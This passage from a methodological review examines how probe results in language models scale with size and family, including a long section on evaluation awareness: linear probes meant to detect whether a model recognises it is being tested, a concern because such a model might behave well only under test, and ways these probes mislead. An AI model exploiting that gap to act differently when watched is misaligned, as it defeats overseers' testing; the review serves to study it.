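Each instruct model starts from the base model beside it, so there are at most six independent points. Averaging each pair leaves the rank correlation almost unchanged at −0.83, but the p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.06. Gemma's base model became numerically unstable in its deeper half, and leaving out the Gemma pair gives a correlation of −0.70 with a p-value of 0.23.

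From Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity fell by 0.007 in the base models and rose by 0.053 in the instruct models. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and depth and nearly the same size, but their similarities differ by 0.110 in the base models and 0.189 in the instruct models. The similarity therefore differs more between these two recipes than between the two Llama sizes.

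Jeong also compared the directions for 21 emotion categories in each model and found that the spread of their pairwise similarities shrank as size rose, with a rank correlation of −0.89. After averaging the model pairs, the correlation is −0.94, with a p-value of 0.02. The meaning of this trend is less clear, because Jeong concludes that larger models differentiate emotions more, but Jeong's methods section describes a *high* spread as the sign of differentiation. In the two Llama models, the spread again moved in opposite directions, falling slightly in the base models and rising slightly in the instruct ones.

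Jeong also argues that families preserve their emotion geometry across sizes. Among the five instruct models other than Gemma, the two Llamas had the most similar pattern of emotion directions, with a correlation of 0.92 against an average of 0.83 over all ten pairs. This is suggestive, but any given pair would rank first by chance one time in ten. Jeong also takes the depth of the best layer for reading emotions as a family trait, because it was 39.3% of the way through Llama 3.2 and 37.5% through Llama 3.1. However, Mistral's best layer, at 40.6%, was closer to Llama 3.2's than Llama 3.1's was.

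Jeong used one extraction procedure for all twelve models, which was necessary because the results depend on the procedure. In a further test, emotion directions read from passages about emotions and directions read from text the model itself generated gave patterns with a correlation of only 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.09 in Mistral 7B. Changing eight settings within the generation method, such as the token position and the number of samples, lowered the correlation to 0.03 and 0.02. A size trend assembled from several papers' published values could therefore reflect differences in procedure.

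### Grammaticality in 25 models

In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) studied a larger mixed sample of 25 base models from five families (nine Pythia, five OLMo, four GPT-2, four Qwen3 and three Llama), with 14M to 14B parameters. They tested whether a probe could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using the difference between the average vectors of the two classes. They always probed the final layer, so deeper models gained no advantage from having more layers to search.

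Li and Kim fitted probes on one grammatical contrast and tested them on others, using 40 datasets. A probe counted as successful if it beat probes fitted to shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points. At the end of the sentence, the success rate ranged from 8% for Pythia 14M to 94% for Llama 3.1 8B. Model size explained 59.0% of the variance in success at that position and 51.5% at the word where the sentence became ungrammatical. These shares correspond to correlations of about 0.77 and 0.72.

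A separate experiment compared the probe with the usual test of whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability. The probe did worse than this test in small models, by up to 13 percentage points, and better in some large ones. The probe's score minus the test's had a correlation of 0.79 with log model size.

With 25 independent models, a correlation of 0.40 would be enough for p below 0.05, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the size correlations pool all the models without a term for family. This matters less when size varies more within families. About 76% of the variation in log size (measured as squared distance from the mean) lies within families in Li and Kim's sample, compared with 26% in the constructed example, which makes it much harder to explain the correlations purely by differences between families.

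Pythia supplies about 70% of the within-family variation, so an analysis that compared models only within families would mostly reflect Pythia. Pythia 14M, a very small and weak model, alone contributes 28% of the total variation in log size and so has a large influence on the fitted line. There is good evidence that grammaticality probes do better on larger models across this range, but weaker evidence that the same slope holds for Llama or Qwen3. The success criterion also has no untrained-model baseline to separate the effect of learning from that of width.

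### Adjusting for family

The most direct correction gives each family its own starting level:

score = α(family) + β × log(size) + error

The intercept α absorbs everything a family's models have in common. The slope β then depends only on comparisons between models in the same family, and in the constructed example it is exactly zero. The method assumes that size has the same effect in every family and that nothing else affecting the score changes with size within a family.

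Many researchers instead use random intercepts, which treat the family levels as draws from one distribution. This makes the slope estimate more precise, but it also lets some of the differences between families affect the slope. The method assumes that a family's general quality is unrelated to the typical size of its models, which is false in the constructed example. In 1978, the economist Yair Mundlak proposed a correction that here means adding each family's average log size as a second predictor, which separates the slope within families from the slope between them. In the example, the slope is then zero within families and 0.14 per tenfold increase in model size between them.

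Letting the slope vary by family avoids assuming that size has the same effect in every family. This can be necessary, as the different slopes of Wu and Wei's two Qwen curves suggest. But a line through two sizes always fits perfectly, so estimating the uncertainty of a family's slope from its own data requires at least three sizes.

Leave-one-family-out tests repeat the analysis with each family removed in turn. If removing one family eliminates the pooled slope, the trend depended on that family. In the constructed example, removing either family reduces the slope from 0.10 to zero. A stricter version predicts the missing family's scores from the others, which assumes that the missing family is typical.

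Resampling by family, also called a cluster bootstrap, draws whole families at random with replacement and refits the line each time. In the example, half the draws contain only one family and give a slope of zero, and the other half give 0.10. The method assumes that families are independent and numerous enough to represent the variety of recipes. Five families allow only 126 distinct draws, and the resulting intervals tend to be too narrow. Bellibatlu and colleagues had at most eight developers. They instead used a formula that accounts for a small number of groups, because they consider the usual normal approximation optimistic with so few.

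Another check is to fit the trend on smaller models and predict a larger one before measuring it. This assumes that the relationship keeps the same form outside the fitted range. A trend can also easily pass this check by accident. In the constructed example, a line fitted to the other five models predicts 0.83 for the 70B model, close to the true 0.80, even though size has no effect. A better test compares the prediction with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that the new model will score the same as the next smaller model in its family, which here gives exactly 0.80.

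### Using compute or capability instead of size

Some differences between families arise because developers train models of the same size on different numbers of tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a 7B model trained on 10 trillion tokens uses about as much compute as a 70B model trained on 1 trillion. Plotting scores against compute accounts for this difference, but not for better data or distillation.

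Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, went further, using about 100 public models without training any new ones. The method summarises benchmark results as a few underlying capabilities and assumes that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. For one capability S and training compute C, this amounts to

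S = θ(family) × log(C) + ν(family)

Performance on other tasks is then a function of S, and the function is the same for all families. Ruan used this function to predict how abilities that seem to appear suddenly would develop, based on small models, and how GPT-4 would perform on agent tasks, based on simpler benchmarks.

A researcher studying representations could put S on the horizontal axis, and models from many families might then fall on one curve. For probes or geometry, a shared curve is an extra assumption, because two models with equal benchmark scores may still represent a category differently. The choice of benchmark also matters, as it did for neighbour overlap between language and vision models.

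Using capability instead of size as the axis changes the question. If size improves a representation by making the model more capable, comparing models of equal capability removes the effect the researcher wanted to estimate. A trend with capability shows that more capable models have a certain kind of representation, but not what would happen if a developer made a model larger.

### Independent contrasts on a family tree

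Family intercepts treat all models in a family as equally related. Two Llama 3.1 models, for example, probably have more in common than either has with a Llama 1 model. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes the same weakness in studies of human languages, where family-level intercepts ignore the structure inside families and assume that dependence is equally strong in every family.

Felsenstein's solution uses the whole tree. Each branch has a length, which represents how much change one would expect along it. Applied to models, the procedure would be:

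1. Take two neighbouring models and subtract one's log size and score from the other's.
2. Divide both differences by the square root of the total branch length between the two models. The result is called a contrast.
3. Replace the pair with their common ancestor. Its values are a weighted average of theirs, with more weight on the model with the shorter branch. Lengthen the ancestor's own branch to allow for the error in this estimate.
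4. Repeat until one point remains, then fit a line through the origin to the contrasts.

Six models give five contrasts. In the constructed example, four compare models within a family and show no difference in score. The fifth compares the family averages. If each model's own branch has length 1 and the branch leading to each family has length 9, the correlation falls from 0.86 to 0.30, and the slope falls from 0.10 to 0.01 per tenfold increase in model size. If the family branches have zero length, the six models are equally related and the correlation stays at 0.86.

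The method of independent contrasts assumes that traits change by Brownian motion, meaning many small random steps whose total variance grows in proportion to branch length. *Unifying approaches from statistical genetics and phylogenetics for mapping phenotypes* (Schraiber, Edge and Pennell, 2024) explains that, under this assumption, the method is equivalent to a regression in which related species have correlated errors. The paper also shows that adding variables for the main groups in the tree can reduce false positives. For language models, such a variable would act much like a family intercept. It could be useful because a developer may change its data or training method abruptly, which small random steps describe poorly.

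Researchers have built suitable trees. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) inferred relationships among 111 open and 45 closed models from their outputs. They treated each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of the continuation as the version of that gene, and their trees matched known relationships well. *LLM DNA* (2025) also recovered much of the known history of model families from outputs. However, no study appears to have used independent contrasts to test a claim about model size.

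Correcting for ancestry among models calls for caution. *Shedding light on the ‘dark side’ of phylogenetic comparative methods* warns that biologists often fail to check whether the tree's shape, its branch lengths and the assumed process of change are correct. With language models, a tree built from outputs may place two models together because both are large and capable, and correcting for that tree would remove part of the size effect. How researchers access the models can also distort the distances between them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that when a chat template surrounds every prompt, the first four characters of a reply are mostly a standard opening. Ancestry among models is also not strictly a tree, since a model can learn from another developer's outputs or combine several models' parameters.

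### When the corrections fail

If each family has only one size, family intercepts fit the scores perfectly and the slope on size can't be estimated. Any apparent effect of size must then come from comparisons between recipes. Random intercepts or a tree can produce an estimate only by assuming how those recipes vary.

With two sizes per family, each family supplies one difference between the larger and smaller model. By chance, all the differences would go in the same direction one time in 16 with five families and one time in 32 with six. A simple test of direction therefore needs at least six families, all agreeing, to reach p below 0.05. A test that also uses the size of each difference can reach that threshold with fewer families, but it needs an assumption about how the differences vary.

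A confounder that changes with size within every family is harder to handle, because collecting more families does not help. Suppose parameter count has no effect on a probe's AUROC, but halving the learning rate raises it by 0.03. If every developer halves the learning rate for each tenfold increase in size, AUROC will rise by 0.03 per tenfold increase in every family, and a regression with family intercepts will estimate that slope. Leaving out any family will not change the estimate, resampling will give a narrow interval around it, and the fitted line will correctly predict the AUROC of the next larger model.

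In general, the estimated slope is

β + γδ

where β is the effect of size, γ is the effect of the confounder on the score, and δ is how much the confounder changes with log size within a family. Adding the confounder to the regression can separate the two effects only if developers report it and some models depart from the usual pattern. Otherwise, someone has to train models in which size and the confounder vary separately.

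## Evaluation awareness: a trend across families and its retest

Evaluation awareness usually means a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. The studies in this section measure only whether a linear probe can use a model's activations to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts (those from ordinary use).

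In 2025, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* showed that linear probes could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in one model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. That September, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues concluded in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that this separation grows with model size, following a power law across four families.

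### How the probe works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take 203 short contrast prompts, such as a question asking whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation, with the answers (A) Yes and (B) No. One version of each prompt fits a test and the other fits deployment.
2. At each layer, average the activations for each version and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, this gives the probe direction v = (mean test − mean deployment) / ‖mean test − mean deployment‖.
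3. Run 400 different prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark of what models know about their own circumstances. Half are test prompts and half are deployment prompts. Project every token's vector onto v and average the results, which gives one score per prompt.
4. Compute the AUROC of these scores at each layer, and report the best layer.

Chaudhary and colleagues plot how far the AUROC is from 0.5. A probe with an AUROC of 0.30 ranks the prompts in the wrong order, but it counts the same as one with an AUROC of 0.70. They also choose the best layer using the same 400 prompts on which they report results, which can favour deeper models.

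### Fifteen models or ten

The paper reports 15 models, from 0.27B to 70B parameters. Its methods section lists only ten outside Qwen: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and GPT-OSS-20B. The other five may be Qwen2.5 models, which Chaudhary and colleagues measured but left out of the main analysis.

Most of the evidence about size comes from Gemma 3, which supplies about 80% of the within-family variation in log size across the ten models. GPT-OSS appears at only one size, and Phi-3 and Llama 3.1 allow one size comparison each. The largest Gemma 3 model, at 27B, departs from the trend. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that safety training may have suppressed the signal in that model, but say they have no direct evidence for this.

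A power law would mean that each doubling of size multiplies the distance from 0.5 by the same factor. The paper supports the power law with a smoothed line through the points and gives no exponent or confidence interval. A rising power law cannot hold indefinitely, since the distance cannot exceed 0.5.

The measurement can change with the chat template even when model size is fixed. Chaudhary and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B with its default template and two alternatives, and the default gave a substantially higher peak. They took this as a reason to use each developer's own template, which is sensible for studying one model. Across families, however, the template changes along with the developer, so differences between points on the chart may come partly from the templates.

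### Leaving out Qwen

Chaudhary and colleagues give two reasons for excluding Qwen. The smaller Qwen models had an unusually strong signal concentrated in late layers, unlike in the other families. Other researchers had reported that Qwen's training data included benchmark data. Their appendix shows that the signal did not rise with size in Qwen2.5.

The first reason makes the conclusion partly circular. If families could be removed for disagreeing with a trend, agreement among the remaining families doesn't support the claim that the trend holds across families. Qwen was also part of an earlier plan for the project. An older abstract, still visible in Chaudhary and colleagues' forum post, *evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, says that the project would examine the Qwen and LLaMA families.

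Excluding one family can make a large difference when there are so few. Suppose size has no effect, and each of four families is equally likely to trend up or down. All four will agree one time in eight. If the researcher may drop one dissenting family, the chance of apparent agreement rises to five in eight.

Contamination can be a good reason to exclude a family, but researchers should set the criterion before seeing the results and apply it to every family. Gemma 3 27B also broke the trend but was kept in the analysis. Publishing the Qwen results in the appendix was right, because it let readers see what the exclusion had removed.

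### Manek's retest

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied the same method to 11 models from three families, including six sizes of Qwen2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether each SAD prompt came from a test or deployment. In the table, a depth of 0 is the start of the network and 1 is the end.

| Model | AUROC at best layer | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
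|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
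| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

As model size increases, AUROC fluctuates in Qwen2.5 and falls steadily in Gemma 2. The smallest Llama has the highest AUROC of all, although it was barely better than chance when asked and gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts. Manek concludes that a universal power law does not hold.

With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.025, and the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.035, or less if the same prompts are hard for both. Qwen2.5's drop of 0.102 from 3B to 7B is about three times that, so it is probably more than noise from the choice of prompts. The smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models differ by 0.019, which such noise could easily produce. Gemma 2's total fall of 0.170 is much too large to be explained this way.

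Manek also tested whether the models had memorised SAD. In the first test, Manek gave each model the first 60% of each of 50 questions to continue. The overlap between the continuations and the real text, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.114 and 0.158 for every model, and Qwen did not stand out. The second test measured how surprising the SAD test prompts were to each model, as a ratio to similar questions from elsewhere in the benchmark. Memorised prompts should be less surprising, which would put the ratio below 1, but the ratios ranged from 1.18 to 6.31.

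These checks make simple memorisation of the SAD prompts unlikely. The earlier evidence of contamination in Qwen concerned mathematics benchmarks, so it was not direct evidence about SAD. But Qwen2.5 had the lowest average ratio of the three families. Manek acknowledges that the comparison questions partly overlapped with the test prompts and that neither check would detect wider exposure to writing about AI evaluations.

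### The slopes in Manek's table

Manek does not fit a slope, but the table makes it possible to do so using the sizes in the models' names.

| Models | Change in AUROC per tenfold increase in size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 | −0.07 | −0.15 to 0.01 |
| All 11, with a separate level for each family | −0.05 | −0.15 to 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.08 |
| Gemma 2 | −0.15 | too few models |

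The pooled slope is negative, but its interval includes zero, and removing Llama 3.2 1B alone shrinks the slope to −0.05. These models therefore do not support a general rise or establish a general fall. The three Gemma 2 scores lie almost exactly on a straight line, but with errors of about 0.025 each, they can only line up that well by luck. A standard regression would give a very narrow interval for their slope, which would understate the uncertainty.

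With only three of these models, the trend could rise or fall with size, depending on the three chosen. Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B score 0.711, 0.756 and 0.792, a steady rise of about 0.10 per tenfold increase in size. Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 27B score 0.873, 0.690 and 0.586, a fall of about 0.20 per tenfold increase. Of the 36 ways to pick one model from each family, 5 give a fitted line that slopes up and 31 give one that slopes down.

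### How far the two studies conflict

Manek's study tests generality rather than directly replicating the original. The original main analysis used Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, while Manek used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. The only family in both studies is Qwen2.5, which Chaudhary and colleagues excluded from their main analysis. The studies agree well on Qwen2.5. Both found no rise with size, and in both the best layer was late in small models but was layer 2 in the 32B model. Manek therefore confirmed Qwen2.5 as an exception and added Gemma 2 as a second, but did not retest the trend in the families that produced it. The models within Manek's other two families also differ in more than size, since the smaller Gemma 2 models and both Llama 3.2 models learned partly from larger models.

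Chaudhary and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

### What the probe may be detecting

Manek's more positive claim is that the best layer moves earlier as models grow. As one possible explanation, Manek cautiously suggests that larger models represent the evaluation context more abstractly and have it available sooner. The results for the largest Qwen models suggest a less interesting explanation.

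A depth of 0.021 in Qwen2.5 14B corresponds to the first of 48 layers, and Manek reads the vectors just before each layer's attention step. By the paper's numbering, these vectors are the token embeddings, before any token has received information from another. Their average depends on which tokens a prompt contains but not on their order. The probe direction comes from the token of the appended answer, so at this depth it can reflect only the difference between answer letters such as A and B. If the numbering is off by one, the vectors have still passed through only one layer.

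An AUROC of 0.754 at that depth probably means the two sets of SAD prompts use different words, so that even a nearly arbitrary direction separates them. A classifier that only counts words could test this, as could a probe that uses random directions with the same search over layers. Neither study reports a random-direction control or an untrained-model baseline for its probes.

The sign of the scores also raises doubt about whether Manek's direction captures the idea of being tested. The direction points from deployment towards evaluation, but the AUROC calculation treats deployment as the positive class. Read literally, an AUROC above 0.5 means that the deployment prompts lie further towards "evaluation" than the test prompts do. Manek warns against interpreting the sign, because the direction comes from answer tokens while the scores average over whole prompts. The warning is reasonable,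 but a direction that captured that idea should keep its sign when the prompts change.

A low AUROC may also mean only that the direction transfers poorly from the 203 contrast prompts to SAD. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* used this method on Gemma 2 9B Instruct and got an AUROC of 0.707. When it instead fitted a logistic-regression probe to SAD prompts and tested it on rewritten versions of other SAD prompts, the AUROC was at least 0.98. The mean-difference probe can therefore miss most of the information that separates the prompts, even when nearly all of it is present in the activations. So the fall from 0.756 to 0.586 in Gemma 2 does not show that the larger model is worse at distinguishing tests.

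Separating the prompts is also easier than recognising a test, because test prompts often look like benchmark questions. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a logistic-regression probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests of similar length. She then rewrote chat requests as benchmark questions, for example by adding four answer options. The probe labelled 94.5% of these as tests, but almost none of the requests she rewrote in a formal, academic tone without a benchmark layout. It was therefore responding to the layout and not the style.

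Devbunova then added both rewritten requests and conversational test prompts to the training data, so that layout no longer predicted the label. The new probe mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. This may show that the model represents a prompt's purpose separately from its format. But all the conversational test prompts came from one dialogue dataset, so the probe may instead have learned to recognise that dataset.

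Her experiment shows that a trend in the AUROC of this kind of probe could be a trend in how clearly models represent multiple-choice layout. It does not prove that the earlier probes detected format, because it covers one model and uses a different training set from the 203 contrast prompts.

### More families, same method

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* is also the broadest retest so far, applying the mean-difference method to part of the same SAD task in dozens of models. The table gives results for six series, with slopes calculated from the reported AUROCs.

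| Series | Sizes | AUROC at best layer | Change per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 instruct | 1B, 4B, 12B | 0.680, 0.755, 0.810 | +0.12 |
| Gemma 3 base | 1B, 4B, 12B | 0.761, 0.772, 0.696 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 2 instruct | 2B, 9B | 0.687, 0.707 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2 instruct | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B | 0.707, 0.659, 0.675 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3, thinking off | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | 0.718, 0.750, 0.748, 0.727, 0.684 | −0.02 |
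| Llama 3.2 instruct | 1B, 3B | 0.860, 0.696 | −0.34 |

AUROC rises with model size in the Gemma 3 instruct models. This supports Chaudhary and colleagues' result, at least up to 12B, in the family that matters most to it. In the base versions of the same three models, AUROC falls at 12B, so post-training can change the direction of the trend even within one family.

The Llama 3.2 results nearly match Manek's 0.873 and 0.694, so different researchers can get very similar results with this method. They also suggest that Manek used the instruct versions, since the base versions scored 0.770 and 0.757. The Gemma 2 results agree less closely. From 2B to 9B, the score fell by 0.096 in Manek's study but rose by 0.020 in this one, and the best layer of the 9B model was near the end of the network in one study and near the start in the other. The decline in Gemma 2 and its shift in best layer both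 need another replication.

The same study also tested how well models could classify conversations as tests or deployment when asked. Scores on this task did rise weakly with size, by about 0.07 in AUROC per tenfold increase. Instruction tuning raised them by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, which on that trend is equivalent to a roughly 5- to 270-fold increase in size. These scores did not correlate significantly with the probe results.

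The study also tested its Gemma probes on Devbunova's prompts, which vary format and purpose separately. The three Gemma 3 instruct models, whose AUROC had risen clearly on SAD, scored 0.745, 0.673 and 0.728.

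## Size comparisons within one released model family

Many researchers avoid differences between developers by comparing models from the same family, such as Qwen2.5 7B and 72B. This removes a good deal of variation, but training can still differ within a family. Developers often train the small models on much less text than the large ones, and some no longer train the small ones from scratch.

### What changes with size under one name

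The figures below come from three technical reports, *Gemma 2* (2024), *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Ministral 3* (2026), and from Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* model card. Pruning means removing parts of a trained model to make a smaller one.

| Family | Pretraining tokens | How the developer made the smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 2 trillion; 9B: 8 trillion; 27B: 13 trillion | Distilled the 2B and 9B, but trained the 27B from scratch |
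| Gemma 3 | 1B: 2 trillion; 4B: 4 trillion; 12B: 12 trillion; 27B: 14 trillion | Used distillation in pretraining |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B and 3B: up to 9 trillion | Pruned a larger model, then distilled from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | Distilled the lightweight models from stronger ones |
| Ministral 3 | 1 to 3 trillion | Pruned a 24B model in stages, to 14B, 8B and 3B, distilling at each stage |

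The largest Gemma 2 model was trained from scratch, while the two smaller ones were distilled. Google's tests suggest that this difference matters. A 400M model distilled from a 7B teacher reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17, the same as a 1B model, 2.5 times its size, trained from scratch. Manek's three Gemma 2 scores fell with size, but because the training method also differed, size may not be the reason for the fall.

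Among the Gemma 3 instruct models, the AUROC for evaluation awareness rose from 1B to 12B, but the amount of training text also rose sixfold, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Post-training can vary with size too. Mistral found that its usual fine-tuning made the 3B reasoning model repetitive and prone to endless answers, so it trained that model, but not the other sizes, to imitate Magistral Small 1.2.

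Developers train one large model and cut smaller ones from it mainly to save computing. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) found that this method gave better accuracy with less computing than training each model from scratch.

### How a small model inherits a large one's representations

In ordinary pretraining, the target at each position is the single token that came next in the text. In distillation, the target is the teacher's whole probability distribution over possible next tokens. The small model, or student, learns to minimise

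−Σ P_T(x | context) × log P_S(x | context)

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens x, and P_T and P_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. If the teacher gives 90% to "Canberra" and 6% to "Sydney", the student learns about both from one example. To match such distributions, it has to tell apart the contexts that the teacher tells apart.

For the last layer, we can work out what a perfect match would imply. A model multiplies its final activation vector h by an output matrix W to get one score per token, then turns the scores into probabilities. If the student's probabilities equal the teacher's in every context, the scores can differ only by a constant within each context:

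W_S h_S = W_T h_T + constant

The matrix W_T has one row per token, over 100,000 in these models, and only a few thousand columns. One can therefore normally solve for h_T, and the solution is a linear function of h_S. If a linear probe can read a category from the teacher's last layer, another linear probe could then read it equally well from the student's.

Real students match their teachers only approximately, partly because a narrower vector may not hold all the information in the teacher's. The argument also establishes nothing definite about the middle layers, where probes often work best, because a student could compute the same distinctions there but arrange them differently.

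Pruning carries the larger model's middle layers into the smaller one more directly. Mistral ran text through the larger model, found the directions along which its activations varied most, and projected the whole network onto those directions. If two concept directions lie within the part that Mistral kept, the cosine similarity between them is the same in the pruned model as in the original, although further training can change it. The trained models differed from their parent in more than size. For example, Ministral 3 14B scored 67.6 on a mathematics benchmark, while its 24B parent scored 55.8.

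A size trend in a family like this shows how much of the large model's representation remains after compression and retraining. It may be much flatter than the trend among models trained separately.

Pruning one model in different ways can also create useful comparisons. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes two 4B models made from Llama 3.1 8B. One has all of the parent's layers but a width of 3,072 instead of 4,096, while the other has the full width but half the layers. Because they share a parent and are nearly equal in size, a researcher could use them to compare the effects of width and depth.

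### The 2023 probes for space, time and truth

Two studies from 2023 compared models of different sizes in Meta's Llama 2 family. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes to predict where a place is or when an event happened. The probes did better as model size increased from 7B to 13B to 70B. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth*, used probes to classify short factual statements as true or false, and concluded that large enough models represent truth linearly.

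Llama 2 is better suited to comparing model sizes than most later families because Meta trained every size from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. But three sizes in one family are weak evidence of a trend and cannot show whether it holds in other families. The results gave good reason to expect that size has an effect, but they were not enough to estimate it.

### Wu and Wei's scaling laws

In October 2026, Wu and Wei published their much larger test, which used only base models for its main results. They first had to build new datasets because the public ones were too easy. On each of 14 public safety datasets, a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of at least 0.70. On half of them, a probe reached 0.90 or more with just 32 labelled examples.

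The six datasets consist of minimal pairs, examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the true statement is that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the false one replaces the Army with the Marine Corps. Every false answer is true of someone else, so the answer alone doesn't reveal whether the statement is true. The other datasets cover sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), violations of a content policy, harmful requests, and harmful requests hidden in jailbreak prompts or in documents that an AI agent reads.

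For each model, Wu and Wei trained probes on between 32 and a million labeled examples and tested them on 36,000 others. The last-token probe reads one layer at one token, while the all-layer probe reads every layer at every token. On Qwen2.5 7B, the first has 3,584 weights and the second has 100,352.

With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error followed a power law in model size:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

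Here E is one minus AUROC, N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the fitted error at 1B, and α sets how quickly the error falls as N grows. For truth on Qwen2.5, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. The smallest model (0.5B) has an error of 0.18 and the largest (72B) has one of 0.056. None of the seven models is more than 0.012 from the fitted curve.

Doubling the size multiplies the error by 2^(−α), and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 10^(−α). The table applies this to the truth task.

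| Family | Sizes | α | Error multiplied by, per doubling | Cut in error from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4, from 0.8B to 9B | 0.405 | 0.76 | 61% |
| Gemma 4 | 4, from E2B to 31B | 0.335 | 0.79 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7, from 0.5B to 72B | 0.216 | 0.86 | 39% |
| OLMo-3 | 2, 7B and 32B | 0.174 | 0.89 | 33% |
| Ministral 3 | 3, from 3B to 14B | 0.104 | 0.93 | 21% |

A tenfold increase in size therefore cuts the error by about 60% in one family and 21% in another. Only the two Qwen families cover a tenfold range of sizes, so the other figures in the last column are extrapolations. OLMo-3 has only two sizes, which is too few to test the power law.

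Short series also give unreliable slopes. When Wu and Wei refitted α using only two neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, so the error rose with size for one pair. With three sizes it ranged from 0.10 to 0.28, and with four from 0.17 to 0.25. The slopes for OLMo-3 and Ministral 3 fall within the range that Qwen2.5 gives over a similar span of sizes, so they may not really differ from Qwen2.5's. The steeper slopes of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 fall outside it.

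The evidence is stronger for the direction of the trend than for its steepness. The fitted error fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and family, for both kinds of probe. It also fell on the truth task in two more families, Nemotron-H and Qwen1.5. The trend remained after post-training in Qwen2.5, where the last-token probe gave an α of 0.30 for the instruct models and 0.27 for the base models with the same number of labels.

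### Few labels can make a gradual trend look sudden

Wu and Wei's second law adds D, the number of labels:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

With no labels, the probe's error is 0.5, which is chance. As the number of labels, D, grows, the error falls towards E(N), the lowest value the probe can reach on that model. B sets how quickly this happens and is about 3,400 for truth on Qwen2.5. Because D is multiplied by √N, the probe needs fewer labels on a larger model. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the probe needed about 8,200 labels on the 0.5B model and 240 on the 72B model to get halfway from chance to its lowest error.

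The size trend can therefore look very different in a study with few labels than in one with many. The law gives AUROCs of about 0.83 at 0.5B and 0.94 at 72B with a million labels, but 0.56 and 0.81 with 1,000. A researcher with 1,000 labels might conclude that the small model barely represents truth, when most of the difference comes from the probe needing more examples. The law typically misses by 0.03 on Qwen2.5, and by 0.115 at most, but the difference here is much larger than the typical miss.

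### Predicting the next model

Wu and Wei also fitted their size law to the smallest three or more models of a family and used it to predict the error of the next size up. Of 72 predictions, 72% came within 0.02 of the measured error. Extending a straight line through the two largest models in the fit came that close 54% of the time.

A margin of 0.02 is generous when the error is small, and 53 of the 72 measured errors were at most 0.1. Wu and Wei therefore also counted how many predictions fell within 25% of the true error. The law's predictions did so 72% of the time, compared with 49% for assuming that the next model would have the same error as the last. The 95% interval for this 24-point advantage runs from 8 to 39 points.

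The law's advantage was clearer when the predicted model was much larger. When Wu and Wei used the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B Qwen2.5 models to predict the 7B model, the law and the assumption of no change each came within 0.02 in 64% of cases. For the 72B model, the law did so in 73% of cases and the assumption in 18%.

These tests cover Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, the only three families in the main study with enough sizes. They show that a developer's small models help predict its large ones, but they don't show that parameter count causes the improvement.

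### What else could lower the error

An apparent effect of parameter count could instead be an effect of width, and the data cannot separate the two. Wu and Wei compared how well different quantities predict the error of a model left out of the fit, where lower scores are better. Across the six tasks, parameter count scored 0.216 and width 0.219. On truth alone, width did better, at 0.156 against 0.187. Depth did worse in both cases.

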